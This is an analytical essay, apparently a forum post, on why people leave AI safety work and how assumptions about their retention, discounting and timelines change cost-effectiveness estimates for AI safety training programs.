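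Clearer Thinking appears to have recruited respondents through an open link on the Effective Altruism Forum. The link invited people who worked, or had worked, on problems such as AI safety, climate change, animal welfare or global health to describe the psychological challenges involved. People who have had such challenges are more likely to click on such a link, so the percentages are probably higher than in the whole workforce.

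Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, puts the number at about 80. If Clearer Thinking had picked 80 people at random, the margin of error on the 45% would be about 11 points either way. But the survey used an open link, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it, and it's impossible to calculate worst-case bounds like those for the MATS survey.

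The headline results also combine respondents from all causes. If half of the respondents worked on AI safety, an overall figure of 45% could mean 60% in AI safety and 30% elsewhere, or the reverse.

### From considering to leaving

Many more people consider leaving than actually leave. Greenberg mentions no time limit when describing the question, so someone who thought about quitting in 2021 and then stayed would presumably count. The question also covers people who only thought about working less.

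Unless people leave AI safety much faster than they leave science, most of those who have considered leaving will still be there a year later. Suppose 45 of 100 people have considered leaving, and 10 of the 100 leave in the next year, which is about the rate among scientists who began publishing in 2010. Even if all 10 had considered leaving, they would be only 22% of the 45.

It is less clear whether the answer helps to predict who will leave. Both of these invented cases have 45 people who considered leaving and 10 who left:

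| | Left, of the 45 who had considered it | Left, of the 55 who hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| The answer predicts departures | 9 (20%) | 1 (2%) |
| The answer predicts almost nothing | 5 (11%) | 5 (9%) |

The second case could happen if most people leave for reasons that come up suddenly, such as a job offer, a rejected grant application or a partner's new job. Someone can be happy working in AI safety and still leave within six months.

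Clearer Thinking can't contact its respondents again to find out which case is closer to the truth, because they answered anonymously. Anyone repeating the survey could ask respondents to make up a code that only they know, which would link their answers from year to year without identifying them. The call for respondents also included former workers, who could say how long they had thought about leaving before they did, but their answers wouldn't cover people who thought about it for just as long and stayed.

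Burnout can also make people who stay in the field less productive, which retention figures don't measure. In the survey, 52% said psychological challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. One writer in the field used an AI model to estimate that AI safety loses 6% to 7% of its workforce's output to such challenges, with an 80% confidence interval of about 3% to 13%. The writer had only skimmed the model's working and suspected the true loss was larger. The estimate is little more than a guess, but a loss of that size in a single year would be similar to losing 6% or 7% of the staff.

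### How the work might wear people down

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They said new entrants often feel a kind of high because they have found something important that few others take seriously. Some then settle into a constant, low-level state of emergency, compulsively checking the news and unable to slow down. Burnout becomes more common the longer people stay in the field, sometimes in cycles of frantic work and collapse.

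If this account is right, people should become more likely to leave because of burnout the longer they stay in the field. A shortage of jobs mostly pushes people out in the first year or two after a fellowship. In that case, a program that followed its alumni for only two years would see many leave for lack of a job and few because of burnout, and might wrongly conclude that burnout hardly matters. But two therapists' impressions can't establish this pattern, and therapists only see people who seek treatment.

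Several people blame burnout on the moral stakes. One survey respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". A senior program manager in AI safety suggested that this can burn out even people who don't work especially long hours, because they never feel justified in stopping. Greenberg thinks fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action but harms them if it lasts for years. He adds that people may also compete to be seen as the hardest worker. Rodriguez admitted wanting that kind of admiration as well as wanting to do good.

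Working and socializing with the same people may make it even harder to switch off. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people in the field can talk about AI safety over lunch, go home to housemates who work on AI, and spend the weekend with friends from the same circle. A Generator Residency participant saw a fair amount of burnout during the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a workplace used by people from many AI safety organizations.

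The participant described one resident who arrived well connected and fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in AI safety. This person burned out quickly, moved back toward a more conventional career and gave up some of their earlier safety work. They had already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and living among AI safety people made it worse. Workload alone didn't seem to explain what happened. A program that counted only people with full-time safety jobs would record this person as never having entered the field.

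But close social ties may keep other people in. Todd's estimate of how many people leave effective altruism was lowest for members who were highly engaged and socially integrated. Someone whose colleagues, housemates and friends all work in AI safety gets support from them, but also risks losing them by leaving. High retention in such a group could therefore include unhappy people who find it too hard to leave. Nobody has separated the effect of support from the effect of fearing that loss, so it would be premature for a program to discourage its alumni from living together.

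The same participant pointed to age and management. Many people enter AI safety before they know what work suits them or how hard they can push themselves over a long period, and then face a career choice with enormous moral weight. Several residents were surprised that senior people they worked with set unclear expectations and dropped tasks. Some of these senior people were excellent in a crisis but unreliable otherwise. People in mid-career may be less willing to put up with this, because they know what a well-run newsroom or security team looks like and have more established careers to return to.

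The participant acknowledges that this is one person's account of one summer in an unusually intense place, and suspects that other high-pressure fields may have the same problems. The participant planned a SPAR project for autumn 2026 to interview people in AI safety about their relationships and, where possible, to interview their relatives, friends and former colleagues.

### Is it the subject or the job?

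In an online discussion of the survey, a commenter questioned whether AI safety work is unusually distressing at all. It is flattering to think that you are exhausted because you carry the fate of humanity, the commenter argued, when the cause may be long hours, competition for status and an uncertain career. The commenter had a chatbot look for similar figures on PhD students and postdocs:

| Problem | Respondents to Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
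|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had difficulty | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% or 39% had clinical symptoms, depending on the study |
| Depression | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% or 27% had clinical symptoms, depending on the study |
| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% were severely or very severely lonely during the COVID-19 pandemic |
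| Thoughts of leaving | 45% considered cutting back or leaving | 51% considered leaving over work-related mental health |

A chatbot compiled the right-hand column, so anyone quoting it should check the original studies first. Even if every number is right, hardly any row compares the same thing in both groups. Ranking work–life balance among your top concerns is different from being unable to switch off, and "anxiety or worry" can be much less severe than symptoms of a disorder. The two academic figures for anxiety also differ by 22 points. The last row is the closest match, and the academics do slightly worse there, even though their question didn't include cutting back.

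Another commenter objected that the comparison with academia supports the opposite conclusion. Academia is notorious for low pay, insecure contracts and too many PhDs for the available posts, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. The commenter argued that if people in AI safety are just as distressed, something else must be responsible, most obviously the subject itself.

That objection only works if AI safety lacks academia's job insecurity. Kelly-Bene replied that AI safety has it too, because many people move between fellowships, grants and extensions. Kelly-Bene concluded only that similar levels of distress aren't evidence that the subject has an effect, and left open whether it does. This seems right, since both groups combine demanding work with insecure jobs, and comparing their averages can't show how much the work and the insecurity each contribute.

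A better test would compare people inside AI safety who do similar work on different contracts. If distress comes mainly from job insecurity, researchers with permanent jobs should report much less of it than those on six-month grants. If it comes from the subject, the two groups should report similar levels. Greenberg's survey is too small for this comparison, because with 40 people in each group, a difference of less than about 22 points could easily be due to chance.

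The source of people's distress matters for retention because those who suffer from the conditions of the job have a reason to leave, while those who suffer mainly from dread about AI may have a reason to stay. Quitting gets rid of a bad manager or a grant deadline, but not the belief that AI may kill everyone, and it may make that belief harder to live with. According to Rodriguez, some survey respondents told Clearer Thinking that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety.

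Someone else in the discussion noted that the high stakes also bring people into the field and make them work hard. A program that tried to protect its alumni by playing down the danger might leave them calmer but less interested in the work.

*Positive effects of EA on mental health*, however, reports that most respondents to the effective altruism movement's 2022 survey said their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. An earlier survey of 303 people, described in *EA mental health survey results and analysis*, found slightly better mental health among those who were more involved, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

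Both surveys mostly miss people who left because they were unhappy. Suppose 100 people join a movement, it harms the mental health of 30 of them, and 20 of those 30 leave. A survey of the remaining 80 would find only 10 people (12.5%) whose mental health was harmed, and those who had stayed longest would look the healthiest. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* acknowledges this bias. The results still have some value, but they can't rule out that burnout causes a substantial share of departures.

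### Children, partners and places

In *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey Savoie describes asking acquaintances why they had become less committed to effective altruism. Savoie reports no single consistent cause, but says life changes were a large factor for many, including starting work after university, changing cities or employers, marrying and having children. Savoie didn't count how many people gave each reason, and the counts would have been small because at most 21 people in the sample had drifted.

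Savoie suspected that the movement's losses had been artificially low because so few of its members had started families. AI safety's losses could be low for the same reason. Rodriguez says some people working on existential risks are deciding whether to delay having children or not have them at all, because the next few years may be the most important of their careers. A fellow who finishes a program at 27 and puts off having children from 30 to 35 will look settled in a five-year follow-up, even if they leave or go part time once they have children.

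Colleagues' behavior may also contribute to departures that seem to be for family reasons. One commenter under Savoie's post described having a baby and finding that other effective altruists assumed they no longer cared about their work. Nobody asked the children's father, who was also in the movement, whether he wanted to stay at home. The commenter pointed out that people often share news of jobs and projects informally, so they stop telling anyone they think has lost interest. A parent could lose touch with the field this way without deciding to leave. A survey that offered "had children" as a reason would miss how colleagues treat parents, which a program or employer could change.

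A move can have the same effect, because AI safety jobs are concentrated in a few cities and someone who follows a partner elsewhere may find none nearby. In one survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or wanted to, the biggest barrier was a lack of local, well-paid jobs, averaging 3.11 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). More than half were still trying to get into the field, so the answers mostly describe barriers to entering it. People can also regret moving to a hub. According to the Generator participant, some discover that they hate the city or that the move doesn't work for their partner.

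*Mental health on the (AI) periphery* (makataomu, 2026) describes trying to start a career in AI safety far from the hubs, in a region with few people in the field, and repeatedly mistaking signs of poor mental health for a lack of discipline. The author put off writing about it for about six months, partly because transformative AI seemed so close. But the depressive feelings went back many years, so AI safety can't have been their only cause.

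### Changes of belief and of cause

Some people leave because they change their minds about AI risk, about what would reduce it, or about whether anything can. Others decide that the field is badly run or that its research mainly helps AI companies. Loss of hope is especially hard to separate from other reasons for leaving. In Greenberg's survey, 29% reported "hopelessness or depression", a category that covers both people who have concluded that the problem is unsolvable and people who are ill.

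Rodriguez reasons that her work makes no difference if humanity is doomed whatever people do, or was never in danger, so she acts as if it could make a difference. This gives people a reason to keep working even when they think success is unlikely, but the argument is weaker for someone who could do more good elsewhere. Someone who thinks their AI safety work has a 1% chance of mattering might reasonably switch to a field like global health, where they can see results.

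The retention figures for effective altruism can't show how often people leave AI safety for other causes, or how many join it from them, because someone who changes causes stays in the movement. Savoie, for example, deliberately didn't count it as drift if a person stopped donating to AI safety and gave the same amount for malaria nets.

Public departures show how reasons for leaving can overlap. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced that they were leaving, in part to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). An OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. It is hard to tell whether the Anthropic researcher's departure was a change of career, a loss of hope or a protest, and it could easily have been all three.

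None of the programs or surveys covered so far has published figures for how many people leave AI safety because of burnout, children, a partner's job, a change of belief or another cause, so any ranking of these reasons is guesswork.

If 450 MATS alumni are in the field and 5% to 10% leave each year, that is 23 to 45 people, few enough for someone to interview them all. The reasons recorded would depend on how the interviewer phrased the question. For example, someone's grant might end while they are exhausted and their partner wants to move home. They may not mention burnout if asked for one main reason, but they would if asked for every reason. Asking both questions, and then what would have made the person stay, would show which departures a program could have prevented.

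The reasons people give for leaving may also change over time. A commenter on Savoie's post argued that people tend to change what they do first and then adjust their values to match. Someone who moved for a partner's job and couldn't find safety work nearby might say three years later that they had never found the case for AI risk convincing.

### Therapy groups and other support

The support program with the most data is the CBT Lab, which the nonprofit Rethink Wellbeing runs for effective altruists. Participants support each other in groups and use cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behavior. Rethink Wellbeing reports that more than 150 people took part in the first three cohorts, and it measured changes in their wellbeing over 12 weeks.

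In one year's results, participants reported a 16% rise in wellbeing, a fall of roughly 20% to 30% in symptoms of depression and anxiety, and a productivity gain equivalent to about eight extra working hours a week. That gain, a fifth of a normal working week, would be remarkable for a three-month course. But participants estimated it themselves, and people who have just finished a course tend to want it to have worked.

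People also tend to join such programs when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better three months later without any help. Suppose participants' average anxiety score falls from 12 when they sign up to 9 when they finish, while the average for people on a waiting list falls from 12 to 10 over the same period. The program then caused only one of the three points of improvement. Without a comparison group, you can't tell how much of the improvement it caused.

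None of these results shows whether participants stayed in their jobs. A trial could test this by giving half of the applicants a place now and half a place a year later, but it would have to be very large. If 5% of people normally leave each year and the program halved that to 2.5%, the trial would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Perhaps two to three thousand people work in AI safety, so the trial would have to enroll most of them. About 200 people in each group would be enough if the program halved a leaving rate of 20%. A trial limited to people who say they are seriously considering leaving would therefore be more realistic, and it would also show how many of them leave.

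Rethink Wellbeing planned to make AI safety one of the main target groups for a cohort starting in November 2026. The program is free, but a staff member said it had trouble reaching people outside the forums and organizations where it had contacts. Coaches report similar trouble. One who has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years had received only about a dozen inquiries from them outside conferences, and took on fewer than half. A directory lists 80 providers, but one person in AI safety who had looked for a therapist hadn't found such lists very helpful. There may be enough therapists overall but too few who understand this kind of work, or people may not ask for help until they are close to leaving.

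Other suggestions include peer support groups, training for managers and paid therapy as a standard benefit. Training for managers may be the most promising, because better management would also help people who are confused or bored rather than burned out, but there is no more evidence for it than for the others.

Savoie instead recommended making it harder to leave. People who want to stay altruistic could choose degrees and jobs that are less useful in other careers, so that the easy options are also the ones that do good. This might well raise retention but harm anyone the work makes ill. One person who had left a job working with children for an altruistic career described years of being unproductive and unhappy, and carrying on because others were suffering too. Those years would have counted as a success in a retention figure. When this person finally tried to go back, they could no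 longer do their old job as well and had no equally good alternative.

Time off is easier to defend. If someone would otherwise work in the field for another four years on average, and leaving would lose all of that work, a three-month break makes up for the lost work if it lowers their chance of leaving by a little over six percentage points.

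## How retention changes estimates of a program's impact

Anyone who estimates a training program's impact has to assume how long its alumni will stay in the field. The clearest published method is in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (July 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. The Center had commissioned a model to help it compare field-building programs.

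The model counts quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done today, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their career. The scientist studies adversarial robustness, which means stopping people from fooling AI systems with deliberately misleading inputs. Other work counts for more or less than this, depending on six factors:

| Factor | Compared with | Values the Center uses |
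|---|---|---|
| Role | A research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | The average machine learning researcher | About 0.9 to 1.5 for student programs |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | 10 for detecting hidden flaws planted in models, 0 for topics that hardly bear on safety |
| Productivity | The person's own peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Time discount | Research done today | 0.8 for research a year from now |
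| Staying | Certainty of still working in AI | A curve that falls over the career |

Multiplying these together and adding up over a career gives

research years per participant = role × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = 60

A program's impact is this total minus what the same people would have produced without the program. The Center for AI Safety describes the inputs as first-pass guesses, most of them made second-hand after "a short moment of thought", so the method is more useful than the results.

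### Ten students with a 2% chance

The simplest example is a $200,000 program for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, working from graduation in year 2 until year 60. The program would lead them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. If nobody leaves the field and later research counts as much as research done now, the program adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 years of safety research per student, or 11.6 years in total.

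Now suppose that 10% of those remaining leave each year, starting today:

10 × 0.02 × ∫ 0.9ᵗ d*t*, from *t* = 2 to *t* = 60 ≈ 1.5

That cuts the total by almost 90%. Some of that reduction comes from students who lose interest before they graduate, but even if no one left before graduation, the total would be 1.9.

The Center for AI Safety also values research 20% less for each year it lies in the future. Research t years from now is therefore weighted by 0.8ᵗ if nobody leaves, and by 0.72ᵗ instead of 0.9ᵗ if 10% leave each year (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The totals are 0.57 and 0.32, respectively.

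| Yearly leaving rate | No discount | 20% discount rate | 30% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.6 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Leaving and discounting have the same mathematical effect, which is why 0.57 appears twice. Each also reduces the total by a smaller share when the other is higher. A 10% leaving rate removes 87% of the total with no discount but only 45% at a 20% discount rate, because discounting already gives little weight to most of the years that leavers miss. At that rate, a year of research 10 years from now counts for 11% as much as a year today, and one 20 years from now counts for about 1%.

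Discounting also makes the shape of the survival curve matter less. Without discounting, the three scenarios consistent with 80% retention after two years range from 3.8 to 15.3 career-years per entrant. At a 20% discount rate, they range from about 2.4 to 3.6.

How much retention matters therefore depends largely on the discount rate. In its introduction to the model, the Center for AI Safety argues that research topics often grow exponentially at first, so early work can shape a whole field. If researchers had started studying the inner workings of neural networks a year earlier, that topic might now have 20% more people, and the Center considers even 30% plausible. It acknowledges the opposite view that the most valuable safety work needs more advanced models and so has to wait. Someone who thought research became 20% more valuable each year would value a research year today the same as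 0.23 of a research year eight years from now, whereas at the Center's rate it would be worth six research years by then.

The argument from growth is reasonable for a young field, but it doesn't justify 20% a year for 60 years, since no field grows exponentially for that long. Suppose the rate is 20% for ten years and 3% after that. The ten students are then worth 1.0 research years if nobody leaves and 0.35 if 10% leave each year. Retention changes the estimate by a factor of about three, compared with 1.8 at a constant 20%.

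### What the published estimates leave unclear

The full model adds productivity, staying in AI and time discounting in a single step. The results before and after that step, in research years, were:

| Program | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | 3,100 | 43 | About 70 times |
| ML Safety Scholars, a summer course for undergraduates | 340 | 6.4 | About 50 times |
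| Stipends for undergraduate research | 900 | 17 | About 50 times |
| Student group at a top university | 980 | 50 | About 20 times |

Atlas's estimated impact falls the most because its participants are the youngest and start research latest. The estimate for the student group falls less because the group includes PhD students, who start research soon. The effect is smaller still for people already doing research. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimates a reduction of about 14 times for a prize, a social event and a workshop at a leading machine learning conference.

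The published tables don't show how much of these reductions comes from retention, but discounting alone could explain most of them. At a 20% discount rate, a steady stream of research lasting until year 60 shrinks by a factor of 13 if it starts today, 20 if it starts in two years and 69 if it starts in eight. Those numbers are close to the published ones, but the comparison is rough because researchers retire well before year 60. A stream that starts today and lasts 40 years shrinks by only a factor of nine, which leaves more of the published factor of 14 to be explained by productivity and departures.

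The code is public in the Center for AI Safety's *AI safety cost-effectiveness* repository, so someone could settle this by setting the chance of staying to 100% and rerunning the model.

The model's chance of staying covers all of AI, so it counts a researcher who moves from alignment to a company's advertising algorithms as having stayed. An AI safety program would count that researcher as having left. The model accounts for such moves by lowering the relevance of some students' work after their PhD. Entering a program's safety retention rate as the chance of staying in AI, without removing that drop in relevance, would count the same departures twice. The published examples also give irrelevant work a value of zero, so they leave out any harm from capabilities work.

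The model values only research, so it treats a researcher who leaves to advise a government on AI risk as contributing nothing from then on, although most programs would count that person as retained.

A further weakness is that the Center uses nearly identical staying curves for all the student programs except Atlas, whose participants are younger. This means retention has little effect on how those programs rank, but their alumni may stay for very different lengths of time. Suppose one program's entrants leave at 5% a year and another's at 20%. Over 40 years, each entrant from the first program is worth 3.8 times as much as one from the second, or 1.6 times as much at a 20% discount rate.

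Retention matters more when a funder is choosing between training people and paying for research directly. The Center for AI Safety estimated the value of paying an exceptional scientist $500,000 to do safety research for one year. This estimate includes only that year, so it doesn't depend on retention. It came to 170 research years per million dollars, compared with 340 for the undergraduate stipends and 140 for the student group. If stipend recipients left the field early enough to halve the estimate for stipends, it would equal the estimate for the scientist.

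Retention is far from the largest uncertainty in the model. The Center notes that a program's estimated impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which research topics matter.

### The gap between two curves

Since some alumni would have entered the field anyway, a program's impact is the area between two curves:

career-years added = number of participants × ∫ (share in the field with the program − share in the field without it) d*t*

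Of the 105 people who entered AI safety after its 2022 course, BlueDot Impact credits the course with redirecting most of a group of 20 and with helping the other 85, who were already heading there, to find good roles sooner. BlueDot doesn't say how much sooner, or how long anyone will stay, so the inputs below are only illustrative. They treat all 20 as redirected by the course and give each of the 85 one extra year:

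| | The 20 stay four years | The 20 stay ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Career-years from the 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Career-years from the 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Total | 165 | 285 |
| Total if the course had redirected all 105 | 420 | 1,050 |

If people stay ten years instead of four, the total rises by only 73%, because more than half of the four-year total comes from people whose stay isn't attributed to the course. Crediting BlueDot with all 105 careers would overstate its impact by a factor of 2.5 if people stay four years and 3.7 if they stay ten. At a 20% discount rate, the total is 144 for four years and 174 for ten, so retention makes little difference and acceleration accounts for about half of the impact or more.

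The extra year for the 85 also depends on an assumption about retention. Suppose someone enters the field in January 2023 because of the course, when they would otherwise have entered in January 2024. If they work until 2033 either way, the course adds a year. But if they would burn out after five years whenever they started, they leave in 2028 instead of 2029, and the course adds no career-years. It only moves five years of work forward by a year, which at a 20% discount rate is worth about two thirds of a research year. In that case the undiscounted totals for the course fall to 80 and 200, and depend entirely on how long the 20 stay.

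A program's average retention may be a poor guide to how long the 20 alumni it redirected stay in the field. If they leave at 20% a year and the other 85 leave at 5%, the program would report 69% retention after five years, but only a third of the redirected alumni would remain. Such a difference is plausible, since people who had planned on an AI safety career before they applied are probably more committed to it. A program that can follow up carefully with only some of its alumni should start with the ones it believes it redirected.

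Training might also help people who would have entered the field anyway stay longer, by giving them better skills or a more suitable role. If it lowered their leaving rate from 10% to 8% a year, it would add about 2.2 career-years per person over 40 years, more than twice as much as helping them enter a year earlier. The training programs discussed here haven't published any measurements of this effect.

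### Ten years for each new researcher

Sam Holton, who wrote Arb Research's assessment with Misha Yagudin, assumed that each new researcher from AI Safety Camp would do the equivalent of ten years of research, in order to compare the camp with the Center for AI Safety's estimates. At $30,000 per new researcher, that comes to 333 research years per million dollars. This is close to the Center's figure for the undergraduate stipends, which is 340. Holton mistakenly thought it was similar to the figure for ML Safety Scholars, which is 19.

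Someone replied that Holton's ten years were supposed to be discounted already, which is impossible at the Center's rate. With a 20% discount, even a researcher who never stopped working would produce only five:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 5

The reply also pointed out that the Center counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton then treated the ten years as ordinary ones, worth about 4.5 years after discounting, and assumed that half the new researchers become scientists and the rest contribute nothing. These assumptions lowered the estimate to about 75 research years per million dollars. Holton added that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve it again.

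The same calculation with other lengths of stay shows how much depended on the ten years:

| Length of stay | Research years per $1 million, no discount | At a 20% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50 | 41 |
| 5 years | 83 | 56 |
| 10 years | 167 | 74 |
| 20 years | 333 | 82 |
| 40 years | 667 | 83 |

With discounting, a 40-year career is worth only twice as much as a three-year one. Arb Research's estimates of the camp's cost per new researcher vary tenfold, from $6,000 at the most optimistic to $60,000 at the most pessimistic. Better cost data would therefore improve the discounted estimate more than better retention data would.

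Ten years is a plausible guess for the average stay. It is the average if a tenth of the people leave at the end of each year, which is close to the leaving rate among scientists who began publishing in 2010. But when some people stay for two years and others for 30, using the average overstates impact whenever later work counts for less, because discounting shrinks the long stays more than the short ones. With a 10% leaving rate, each researcher contributes 3.6 discounted years instead of 4.5, and the camp's estimate falls from 74 to about 60.

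The value of a long stay also depends on who pays the researcher. Arb Research points out that if a government or company employs them, the funder who paid for the training gets all of their later work free. If the same funder has to support them with grants, each extra year costs it about $80,000, by Arb's rough figure. Including training, a researcher who stays three years then costs $270,000, or $90,000 per year of work, and one who stays ten costs $83,000 per year. Retention barely affects the cost per year because training costs so little compared with salaries. Such a funder has more reason to care whether new researchers are better than the ones it could already hire.

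### Short timelines and late careers

If AI transforms the world or takes over most research within a few years, as some people expect, it hardly matters whether a fellow who starts in 2027 is still in the field in 2045. In the discussion under Asya Bergal's case for field-building, one commenter who expected AI to surpass top human experts around 2028 guessed that perhaps half of new entrants would never catch up with AI systems at research. Another participant replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research anyway, and much more from helping people understand the situation.

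Timelines can enter the calculation as a date after which further work no longer helps. The table compares people who never leave with people who leave at 10% a year:

| Years until further work stops helping | Career-years if nobody leaves | Career-years if 10% leave each year | Lost to departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 14% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.9 | 22% |
| 10 | 10 | 6.2 | 38% |
| 20 | 20 | 8.3 | 58% |
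| 40 | 40 | 9.4 | 77% |

Short timelines make long retention unimportant, but departures still reduce a program's impact. With five years left, a 10% annual leaving rate loses more than a fifth of the work, and a 20% rate loses 40%. People who leave in their first year reduce the total most. A program whose alumni often leave because they can't find a job should therefore worry about this even if it expects timelines to be short.

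The delay before alumni start useful work also matters. A participant in the same discussion thought that short timelines weakened the case for programs aimed at high school students, but not for most others, because even some university students had begun useful work within a year. If alumni spend three of the five years finishing a degree, they have only two left for useful work, even if they stay in the field.

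Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. He assumed that 10% of the most engaged effective altruists would drop out in the first five years, 7% of the remainder in the next five, and 15% over the following 20. About 70% would stay for the rest of their careers, and someone with 40 working years ahead would be involved for roughly 30 of them. Todd concluded that much of their impact would come from work they did 15 or more years in the future, depending on the discount rate and how much more productive they became.

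That condition turns out to decide the matter. The following table applies different discount rates to Todd's figures. The last column also assumes, for illustration, that people become steadily more productive until they have doubled their output after 20 years:

| Research discount rate | Share of impact after year 15 | The same, if productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 67% |
| 5% | 34% | 44% |
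| 20% | 3% | 5% |

It is realistic to expect productivity to grow over a career. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, most people are most productive between the ages of 40 and 50, which for a 25-year-old fellow is 15 to 25 years away. But with a 20% discount rate, late-career work counts for little even after that growth. Todd and the Center for AI Safety could agree on how many people leave and still disagree about whether alumni's later years matter. Todd's figures are also probably too optimistic for AI safety alumni in general, since they cover only the most engaged effective altruists.

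Most people are unsure about timelines, which makes long careers more important than they would be if the most likely scenario were certain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that work stops helping after five years and a 20% chance that it helps for 40. Someone who never leaves the field can expect 4 useful years from the short scenario (0.8 × 5) and 8 from the long one (0.2 × 40), so two thirds of their expected useful years come from the less likely scenario. If 10% of people leave each year, the short scenario contributes 3.1 years and the long one 1.9, because few people are still in the field during the long scenario's later years.

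However, work in the short scenario may be worth more per year. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected. If each year in the short scenario were worth four times as much, the person who never leaves would get twice as much of their value from that scenario as from the long one. Ord still favored a balanced portfolio for anyone whose timelines are broad. More recently, Todd has described scenarios ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and has argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest.

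Programs can reasonably conclude that the first five years of retention matter on any view, while years 15 to 40 matter a lot only to people who think long timelines are plausible and reject a steep, permanent discount rate. Fortunately, a program can measure five-year retention early enough to act on the result.

Leaving rates also affect what programs should advise their alumni to do. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* gives the example of someone who spends eight years building skills and connections before taking an altruistic job. Over a 40-year career with no departures, the eight years are worthwhile if they make the person more than 1.25 times as productive afterwards. If 10% of people lose their commitment each year, the preparation has to make them about 2.4 times as productive. With a 20% discount rate as well, the figure is about 14 times. Few kinds of preparation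 could raise productivity that much, though a doctorate on a safety topic avoids much of the problem because the student contributes along the way.

### What remains after someone leaves

All of these calculations count a person's impact only until they leave the field, but some of what they started may continue. Arb Research found that AI Safety Camp participants later worked together on Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, and on AI Standards Lab, which grew directly out of a camp project. If the founders of an organization like these left after four years, its staff could continue its work for decades. Follow-on projects from the camp had also raised about $600,000 in outside grants, and the median survey respondent had since been in touch with five people they met there.

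To include this, suppose each year after a person's departure is worth a fraction *f* of a year in the field:

value = years in the field + *f* × years after leaving

Over 40 years, a person with a 10% yearly chance of leaving can expect to spend 9.4 years in the field and 30.6 years outside it. With a 5% chance, they can expect 17.0 years in the field and 23.0 outside it. Halving the chance of leaving raises the person's value by 82% if years outside the field are worth nothing (*f* = 0), but by only 39% if each is worth 20% as much as a year in the field (*f* = 0.2). For someone who goes into capabilities work, *f* could be negative, and keeping that person in the field would matter more than any of the tables suggest.

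A value of 0.2 would be far too high for most alumni. A typical researcher leaves behind papers, but the value of those papers is already included in the years spent writing them and should not be counted again after the researcher leaves. The most likely exceptions are founders and people who trained others. Even for founders, the organization's later work counts as impact only to the extent that nobody else would have started something similar.

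Several programs may also claim credit for the same organization. The camp's organizers list two of Apollo's founders among their alumni, and Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo, started it after taking part in MATS. If both programs counted all of Apollo's work, and BlueDot counted the career of a graduate Apollo had hired, a funder who added the three estimates together would count some of the same years of work three times.
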